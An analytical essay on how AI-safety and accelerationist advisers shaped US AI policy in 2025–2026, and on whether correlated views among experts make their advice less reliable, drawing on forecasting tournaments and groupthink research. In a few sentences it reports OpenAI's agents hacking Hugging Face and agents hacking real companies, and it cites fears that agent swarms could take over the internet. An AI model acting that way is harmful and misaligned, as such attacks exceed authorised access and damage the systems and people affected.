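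Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, went further than Biden's order by saying that companies should release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". His suggestion, which resembled Jeff Alstott's 2023 proposal, made little progress. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

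Officials had changed their minds because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. Several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which companies could volunteer their best models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support. On 21 May, Trump postponed the signing when technology executives were already travelling to Washington for it.

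Sacks had left his post by then but still attended briefings on the order. He reportedly said at first that he would not oppose it, then called Trump to object. He feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, made similar calls. Trump signed a weaker order in early June.

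A few days later, Trump also told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to guard advanced models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The Commerce Department then went much further, sending Anthropic a private letter that restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, apparently because of worries that users could get round the model's safeguards. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had released the model on Tuesday 9 June. It could not easily tell which of its users were foreign, and some of its own staff probably were, so by Friday it had shut the model down for everyone. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) discussed the letter with Chris McGuire, one of the officials behind the 2022 chip controls, though neither had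 seen the text. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) later described the measure as a temporary ban.

McGuire noted that the administration had now imposed its own controls on model exports while not enforcing those it had inherited from Biden. He added that Canadians could not use the model, while loopholes still let chips reach China. His comparison was fair, though he was defending a policy he had helped make.

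Officials who dismissed the AI safety worldview came to want to test models before release, and once stopped one. This is good evidence that a government can reach such policies without longtermist advisers. It is weaker evidence that the earlier advisers didn't matter, because the new policy relied partly on what they had left behind. CAISI could sign agreements with Google in May 2026 because Biden's officials had founded its predecessor two and a half years before.

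### Limits of the comparison

Trump and his advisers took office together, so the reversals of 2025 could reflect his own views as easily as theirs. According to Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, he had not campaigned on AI, which suggests that his advisers had room to shape the policy. But Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, calls him an accelerationist from the start, drawn to a story about beating China, booming markets and enormous building projects. If his advisers were telling him what he already liked to hear, they may get too much credit for the reversals.

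AI also changed over the same period. In January 2025 nobody had to decide what to do about a model like Mythos. By the autumn of 2026 agents had hacked real companies, and the public had become more worried. Musk lobbied against voluntary vetting in May and called for more government oversight in September. His company still had the same commercial interests, so the hacks in between are a likely reason for his change of position.

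People with ties to effective altruism kept trying to influence policy after Biden's officials left. In the week of the planned signing, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First. It asked Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, and that some Trump allies wondered whether it was a front for wealthy interests. Bannon had been warning about AI for some time and did not need a donor to persuade him. Still, some of the pressure for vetting in 2026 may have come from the same network as in 2023, working from outside the government.

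The two weeks around the postponed order are a cleaner test of an adviser's influence. The president was the same, Mythos was already out, and public opinion had little time to move. Agencies had agreed on a text, Sacks objected, and a weaker text followed. That is better evidence of influence than anything public about RAND's part in the 2023 order. But Sacks's effect can't be separated from other influences, because Musk and Zuckerberg also called and Trump may have had his own doubts.

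### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the administration turned from arguing against AI regulation to attacking the people it blamed for the idea. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had just caused alarm in Washington by warning about AI. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself.

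Trump answered on Monday 14 September with a series of social media posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at an *All-In* event, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

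The Pentagon's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", appeared in the same few days. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI.

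Michael's department already had a dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk. In March a federal judge halted the designation and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare* (Albergotti, 2026). The judge observed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude if it distrusted it. In September, shortly after Lutnick described Anthropic and Trump as "in tune", Michael said the designation still stood (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). The Pentagon's hostility to effective altruism is hard to separate from its dispute with Anthropic.

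There is some evidence that the attacks were coordinated. On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The following week, a memo on the movement circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The memo says the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". It began to circulate about a week after the first posts, so it shows an effort to keep the campaign going rather than how it started.

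Money may have helped spread the message. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* followed tracking links in social media posts to a marketing firm, Urban Legend, and concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Some attacked "AI doomers" and others defended Nvidia's sales to China. Several of the roughly two dozen campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks. The links are good evidence of who ran the campaigns, but they don't identify who paid for them. The promotions had been running for more than a year, so they were not a response to the September warnings. Model Republic is connected to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies.

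### Concentrated influence or guilt by association?

The memo is right that a small network built much of the field. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a halt to development, and traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz and Skype's Jaan Tallinn (summarised in Fortune, 2025). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who also works there. Sacks also has a point about former officials, since one of them, Tarun Chhabra, is now at Anthropic.

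Supporters of effective altruism credit the movement with much of this influence. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay helped inspire the movement, wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026) that effective altruists had inspired the AI leaders' calls for a slower pace. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of Giving What We Can, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement was now "really influencing the world".

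The memo's references to abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds don't help an official decide whether Mythos is dangerous or whether 90 days is too long to test it. The memo doesn't tie any of these topics directly to Dario Amodei, who, like his sister, denies belonging to the effective altruism movement. It also accuses effective altruists of putting "future hypothetical people over the living", which is a hostile but recognisable description of strong longtermism. That accusation doesn't apply to Amodei's essay, which was about damage to the internet within a year.

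People with no evident ties to the movement were raising the same alarm. In the week of Trump's posts, seven Democratic and three Republican members of the House asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) describes their letter, which focused on critical infrastructure and the financial system. The members noted that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face, which would be a reason for concern even if effective altruism had never existed.

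The campaign drew attention to a real concentration of money and contacts, but also used it to dismiss claims that officials could have checked. Disqualifying people for their associations can also deprive the government of expertise. Schneider remarked in passing that CAISI had lost its top hire because a former employer was out of favour.

The White House memo describes effective altruism as a threat to American technology. Critics on the left object to the movement for nearly the opposite reason. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Critics evidently can't predict what an adviser will recommend from the adviser's ties to effective altruism.

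The movement's leaders responded by trying to explain themselves. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and he welcomed the attention as a chance to be more open. He also said that global health had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. That may be true of the movement as a whole, but Coefficient Giving heavily favored AI over global health in its 2025 grants.

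Singer defended the movement by arguing that it had warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and that the recent hacks had borne this out. He is right about the warning, and it is a good reason to listen to the people who gave it, but it doesn't show that they are also right about what governments should do. He also cited the hundreds of thousands of lives that effective charities expect to save. That figure is impressive, but it doesn't address a complaint about who advises the White House on AI.

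### The new advisers' own network

Trump's advisers are at least as close to one another as the people they criticise, and they hear one another's arguments every week, as AI safety researchers do on their forums. Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include his *All-In* co-host David Friedberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and Zuckerberg. When Trump announced in September that he wanted a new AI czar, a third *All-In* host, Chamath Palihapitiya, was among the candidates mentioned.

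These advisers have more direct financial interests than a foundation that pays a fellow's salary. Zuckerberg sits on a council that advises the president on science policy, and he lobbied against vetting models of the kind his company builds. Eric Schmidt was in a similar position on the AI commission. Sacks has endorsed a midterm election campaign of more than $100 million that aims to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favour tougher rules. Companies that sell AI to the military have also donated generously to elected officials, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

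A shared interest doesn't make their advice wrong. Investors know what delays cost a company, and a president needs to hear that. The fight over vetting also divided the industry, with Anthropic and OpenAI on one side and the heads of Meta and xAI on the other. That split doesn't fit well with the idea that safety rules simply serve the largest firms.

Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, said that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions" and that his openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead. The first claim has some support. Hassett wanted something like drug approval, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response to Mythos. As for the second, nobody knows how large the lead would be if Trump had listened to other people, and every claim about what advisers achieved has the same problem.

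The accelerationists' main blind spot comes from giving catastrophe so little weight. If the chance of disaster is close to zero, no precaution is worth taking, even the easy one of deciding in advance what to do if that estimate is wrong. When the concern about Fable 5 arose, the administration had published no standards for judging whether a model was dangerous. The ones in its June order were apparently classified. McGuire compared this to a student starting his homework the night before it is due. He conceded that regulating AI is very hard, and that the Biden administration had spent a year on the diffusion rule alone.

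A company that wanted predictable rules was arguably worse off under this approach than under Biden's reporting requirement. Schneider and McGuire worried that investors might lose confidence if the government could shut down any new model without warning. Accelerationists had predicted that regulation would cause this kind of damage, but in June an administration that had promised not to regulate caused it.

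In October Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The intelligence agencies had been competing with the Commerce Department since the spring for control of model testing, and their director now had the job that Sacks once held.

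## Whether agreement among advisers makes their advice less reliable

Both Biden's and Trump's AI advisers came largely from circles whose members already knew one another's arguments. An official who hears the same advice from ten such people has to judge how much more weight to give it than if only one had offered it. Critics of longtermist advisers say that a shared worldview pulls their advice away from what the evidence and the government's own aims would support. Defenders reply that experts often agree because they have studied the same facts.

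### Correlated errors

Averaging several people's estimates works because they err in different directions and the mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes that everyone shares don't cancel. Suppose A is the part of an adviser's expected squared error that the whole group shares, perhaps because they all read the same forecast, and B is the part peculiar to each adviser. Averaging n estimates leaves an expected squared error of

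A + B/n

Extra advisers reduce only the second part. The correlation between two advisers' errors, ρ, is the shared fraction of the total, A/(A + B). Dividing one adviser's error, A + B, by the error of the average gives the number of independent advisers who would do equally well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. It assumes that the advisers are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. If ρ is 0.1, 20 advisers count as about 7 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 2, and recruiting more barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same ceiling for experts who estimate probabilities. Clemen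 and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such limits "remarkably low".

If each adviser is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of 20 independent advisers will be off by about 2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will be off by about 7. An official who treats correlated advisers as independent will therefore be far too confident. Correlation makes the group's agreement less informative than it looks, but this is a milder problem than making the advice wrong, because the average of all 20 is still at least as accurate as one adviser picked at random.

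*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reviews research that found that experts with the same training, methods or data tend to repeat information instead of adding to it. One estimate can also reach an official twice, in different documents. Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending uses Ord's estimates of risk, so an official who reads both works has seen only one estimate of the danger from AI.

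Discussion can make shared errors harder to notice. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of language models estimate quantities that nobody could look up directly, then let the models see one another's answers and revise their own. Three rounds of revision cut the spread of answers within a team by 93 per cent but left the shared error essentially unchanged. This result may not apply to human advisers, but the paper cites a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence among people also made estimates converge without making them more accurate.

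The best-known mathematical argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, and their judgements are independent, the majority of a large group will almost certainly choose correctly. Lundberg (2017) notes that shared information, culture or ideology makes independence less plausible, though the theorem still holds if the average correlation between members' judgements falls towards zero as the group grows. That might happen in a field that recruits widely, but it is less likely in one that keeps recruiting people who share the same forums and reading lists.

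Measuring ρ for AI advisers would require many dated forecasts from each of them on questions that have since been settled. Its value would probably differ by subject, because people who share a view of how fast AI will improve may have separate views about Chinese politics.

### Groupthink and the value of diversity

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups can make bad decisions because their members care so much about unity that they stop examining alternatives. His best-known example was President Kennedy's decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, when several advisers kept their doubts to themselves. Groupthink requires a group that discourages doubt, so it differs from correlated error, which can occur among honest people who never meet.

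Later evidence for Janis's theory of groupthink is mixed. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined 19 international crises and found that the American government tended to get better outcomes when its decision-making was sounder. But when Tetlock and colleagues (1992) coded historical accounts of the kind of decisions Janis had discussed, they found little sign that close-knit groups were more prone to groupthink. Faulty procedures, such as a leader pushing a favourite option from the start, mattered more. Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records Janis had not seen, and thought the presidents' political calculations explained them better than groupthink did.

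The friendships and shared homes in the AI safety community are therefore weaker evidence of groupthink than critics suppose. Groupthink theory also concerns small groups that make decisions together, and a fellow in a Senate office works mostly alongside people from other backgrounds. The handful of officials who arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that compute mattered are closer to such a group, but their public accounts don't show whether any of them held back objections.

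Hong and Page (2004) offered a different reason to worry about like-minded experts. In their computer model, each problem-solver looks for the highest number on a large circle of random numbers, using a simple rule for where to search next. Members of a group take turns, each starting from the best number found so far, until nobody can improve on it. Ten solvers picked at random usually beat the ten who did best on their own, though by a small margin. The top ten tended to use similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places.

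Hong and Page also proved a theorem along these lines. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, that someone in the pool can improve on any answer short of the best, and that the pool is very large. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the result follows almost entirely from these assumptions. In the proof, the group of top performers is in effect many copies of one solver, while the random group is big enough that whenever one member gets stuck, another can improve on the answer. Grim and colleagues (2019) changed the model by making the numbers on the circle less random, so that a rule that worked in one place was likely to work elsewhere. As they did so, groups of top performers began to outperform random groups.

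An official's choice between diversity and expertise should thus depend partly on whether skill carries over from one problem to the next. It clearly does in chip manufacturing, but nobody knows whether it would in a first encounter with superintelligence. In the model, everyone can also see at once whether a new answer is better than the last. Advisers on AI catastrophe rarely get such feedback, so a diverse group of them might just keep disagreeing.

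### When agreement deserves trust

The formula concerns correlated errors, and advisers' opinions can be correlated without their errors being correlated. Doctors agree that smoking causes cancer, and their agreement doesn't weaken the evidence that convinced them. Likewise, if AI safety advisers agree that advanced AI is dangerous, the reason might be that it is dangerous.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives this defence some support. It found that the experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried were more likely to learn them, and the survey can't tell which explanation is right. If outsiders with no stake in the community came to share its view as events unfolded,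 that would be a stronger sign that the agreement comes from evidence.

Every expert group shares some assumptions, so a government that rejected advisers for sharing them could take advice from hardly anyone. A panel of moral philosophers, for example, would look far more united on discounting future welfare than one that also included economists. Trump's advisers share assumptions about regulation and China.

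A small group with an unusual view can also make a government's advice more diverse. Suppose an official already has 20 advisers whose errors correlate at 0.5. Hiring another from the same circle raises the effective number of independent advisers by about 0.004. Hiring an equally accurate adviser whose errors are unrelated to theirs can raise it by 1, but only if the official gives the newcomer about a third of the total weight. If all 21 get an equal say, most of the benefit disappears. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) similarly concludes that when polarised experts form camps that err independently, the best method is to average within each camp and then take a weighted average of the camps.

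This argument favored longtermist advisers more in 2021 than it does now. Few people in government were thinking about language models then, and the officials who took the models seriously were right about how important they would become. The same argument counts against filling most of an AI office with people from the longtermist community.

Agreement may also help experts achieve good policy. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) compares three older fields. Opponents of missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and built links with both American policymakers and Soviet scientists, which helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s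 and missed a chance to involve politicians in managing the technology responsibly.

These cases show that united experts can be influential, but a united group would gain influence in the same way even if it were mistaken. The three cases are also too few and too different to isolate the effect of unity.

Stix and Maas suggest a more useful way to get people to agree on a policy while leaving their deeper disagreements unsettled. They borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" and give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one example. Someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about an AI takeover might both support independent audits. An official has more reason to trust such a recommendation, because a mistake in one person's premises need not affect the other's.

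### Where AI safety advisers disagree

Longtermists and AI safety advisers often disagree about policy, and China is one of their most divisive subjects. Kokotajlo wants a verified agreement with China to delay superintelligence, while other people who take AI risk seriously helped design chip controls meant to keep the United States as far ahead as possible.

Their disagreement depends on how they compare two dangers. Suppose that racing to build advanced AI would raise the chance of losing control of it by 5 percentage points and cut the chance of lasting Chinese dominance by 20 points. Racing would then be worthwhile only if Chinese dominance would be more than a quarter as bad as losing control. Both outcomes matter enormously under longtermism, but the probabilities and the harm of a Chinese-led future have to be estimated separately.

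After a congressional commission called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, effective altruists argued online about whether to support a race. One participant thought that pushing for a race was wrong even if there was only a 5 per cent chance that AI would be hard to control. Another said that many supporters of racing consider an AI that obeys Beijing about as bad as one that nobody controls. A third doubted that the two were comparably bad, since China's values presumably include people being alive and having mostly good experiences.

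The participants also disagreed about what their own policy specialists believed. Some remembered CSET as opposed to escalation, because its early research showed that China was less advanced in AI than many in Washington thought. Others considered its work on export controls clearly hawkish. One suggested that people who move to Washington adopt harder views on China because softer ones put them at a disadvantage there. If so, working in Washington may be changing the advisers' views at least as much as the advisers are changing policy.

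They also differ over whether to pause AI development or only slow it down. In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) listed rival proposals from three organisations and called for more public debate between them. The proposals include a treaty from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most bills before Congress were more modest than either pausing or slowing development. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence was a clear exception.

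A third dispute concerns the AI companies. Some people in the community work for Anthropic, while the Center for AI Safety has publicly accused it of taking severe risks. For years members have argued about whether to copy environmental activists and treat the companies as opponents. According to ethanelasky, people working on one bill had suggested licensing outside evaluators of AI models but excluding any that took money from funders with ties to AI companies. That rule might exclude groups funded by Coefficient Giving, because Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic. Ethanelasky objected that it would keep some of the best evaluators from investigating dangerous incidents, though a critic of the industry could reasonably see it as a sensible precaution.

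An official who consulted only this community would therefore hear serious debate about what to do, but much less doubt that AI may soon become powerful enough to threaten everyone. If that premise is wrong, people who want a treaty and people who want to race China will have made the same mistake, and their disagreements about policy will not protect against it.

### Specialists against skilled forecasters

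The best evidence on that shared premise comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants specialized in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions on many topics.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Specialists and superforecasters then discussed the questions in separate online groups (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. Because nobody can yet score a prediction about 2100, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations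 and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10 per cent of the world's people within five years, as a co-author explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The table's median forecasts for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its median forecasts for AI come from The Economist's account, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

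| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3 per cent | 0.38 per cent |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. After months of debate, neither group had materially changed the other's view, even though participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments.

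Several results suggest that evidence about AI was not the only influence on these forecasts. People who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, as one would expect if a general outlook influenced all three. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were, as one would expect of people who spend much of their time among others who agree with them.

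The specialists were not a neutral sample of experts. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, against a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. Critics can fairly say that the specialists' median forecast partly reflects who took part. But the meetup figures don't show whether people came to effective altruism already holding these views or adopted them there.

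The exact numbers may also depend on how the question was asked. When the institute surveyed members of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought this would affect tournament participants less, because specialists had already considered the question and superforecasters were used to probabilities.

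The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff suggested some of the worried participants. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

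Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. They also gave similar odds, 40 and 30 per cent, that within the next thousand years AI would have some severely bad effect, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing. The groups differed mainly over speed. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

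The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Both groups were relying on a worldview, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show which group's assumptions were misleading it.

The institute looked for future events that would change participants' minds, and found that one of the most informative was whether their peers changed theirs. The researchers thought this was most likely because people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of important new information. That is sensible for each person, but if every member of a group does it, the group has fewer independent opinions than members, and their errors may be correlated.

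### Checking the forecasts against events

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

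| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4 per cent | 9.3 per cent |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

On these questions, people in both groups erred in the same direction, so averaging more of their answers would not have fixed the mistake. The errors also don't fit the common criticism that the AI safety community is caught up in hype, since hype would have led the specialists to expect too much from AI, and they expected too little. Underestimating progress on tests doesn't mean they also underestimated the danger, because a very capable AI might still be easy to control.

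Across all 38 questions, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, which suggests that many errors cancelled out. But people who did well on the short-term questions were no more likely to hold any particular view of long-term risk, so an official cannot use the accuracy of forecasts about 2025 to decide who is right about extinction.

More recent surveys suggest that outsiders have moved closer to the specialists on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers in summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from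 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them roughly in half.

The two groups also agree that AI could soon do serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 per cent chance, that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. These results support the view that people take AI seriously because of evidence, and not only because they belong to a community. They are less informative about extinction, because someone can expect a disaster that kills 50 people and still think humanity is safe. The panel's experts also come from a wider range of fields than the tournament's AI specialists, so the different choice of experts may explain part of the agreement.

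Advisers who disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe may still give the same advice. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying as they would to a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high. That reasoning holds for cheap precautions, but not necessarily for a long halt to AI development.

### Do extinction warnings distract people?

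Critics also worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. A Nature editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans but including 1,500 people in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's ability to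 cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

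In the second experiment, by contrast, the extinction headlines lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop, so the second result may well have been due to chance, though a small effect remains possible.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, while officials have to choose which to focus on, as Sunak did when he set the subject of the Bletchley summit. Officials also hear from advisers repeatedly over months or years, often in private, and a few people may decide what the minister sees. An adviser could therefore change a government's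 priorities without affecting public opinion.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as unemployment and damage to mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want public support for AI rules have a practical reason to talk about present harms. That reason hardly applies to a private briefing for an official who already takes extinction seriously.

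### What would count as evidence of distortion

Neither the tournament nor the headline experiments measured distortion in advice to a government. That would require comparing what advisers recommended with what the evidence at the time supported, given the government's own aims. Showing that an adviser changed a policy would not be enough, because the change might have been an improvement.

Researchers could give advisers from several communities the same classified file and the same goals, and have them write their recommendations separately. If advisers with AI safety backgrounds consistently recommended different policies from the others, their background would be affecting their advice. To show that it was making their advice worse, researchers would also need a standard of quality, such as whether each memo reported the strongest contrary evidence and whether its predictions came true.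 Internal records could give more direct proof if they showed that an adviser had left out a serious option or hidden a doubt.

Nobody will ever be able to tell with confidence from events which extinction forecast was better. Suppose an official in 2026 thinks the specialists' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent are equally likely to be right. If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI extinction, the official's successors should still think there is a 49 per cent chance that the specialists' figure was the better one, because both groups expected survival.

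Predictions about policy are much easier to check. Khan and Flynn forecast in 2020 how chip controls would affect China's industry, and their critics made forecasts too. Researchers could collect such predictions from advisers inside and outside the longtermist network, score them by the same rules, and look for mistakes common to everyone in one group. With enough predictions, they could estimate ρ, which would give officials a better idea of how many independent opinions they were getting.

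## Public consent and rules for balanced advice

Advisers can be right about a danger and still steer a government towards policies the public never agreed to. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge respectively, raised this objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a small group with unusual values had too much say over which risks matter to everyone.

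Cremer and Kemp call this group's outlook the techno-utopian approach, and in a revised version (2024) they still consider it by far the most influential in the field. It combines strong longtermism with transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanists value the prospect of enhanced or digital beings with far better lives than ours. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible in the universe, so they count each extra happy life as a gain. Few writers accept all three beliefs in full, and Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type.

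Nick Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe would include a future in which humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would rank that future alongside extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the approach is unrepresentative is suggestive but thin. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, 90 per cent of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men. But philosophers don't agree on any moral theory, so a field built on a different one would also be unrepresentative, and nobody has asked the wider public about the approach as a whole. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object to relying on one such view when so much is uncertain.

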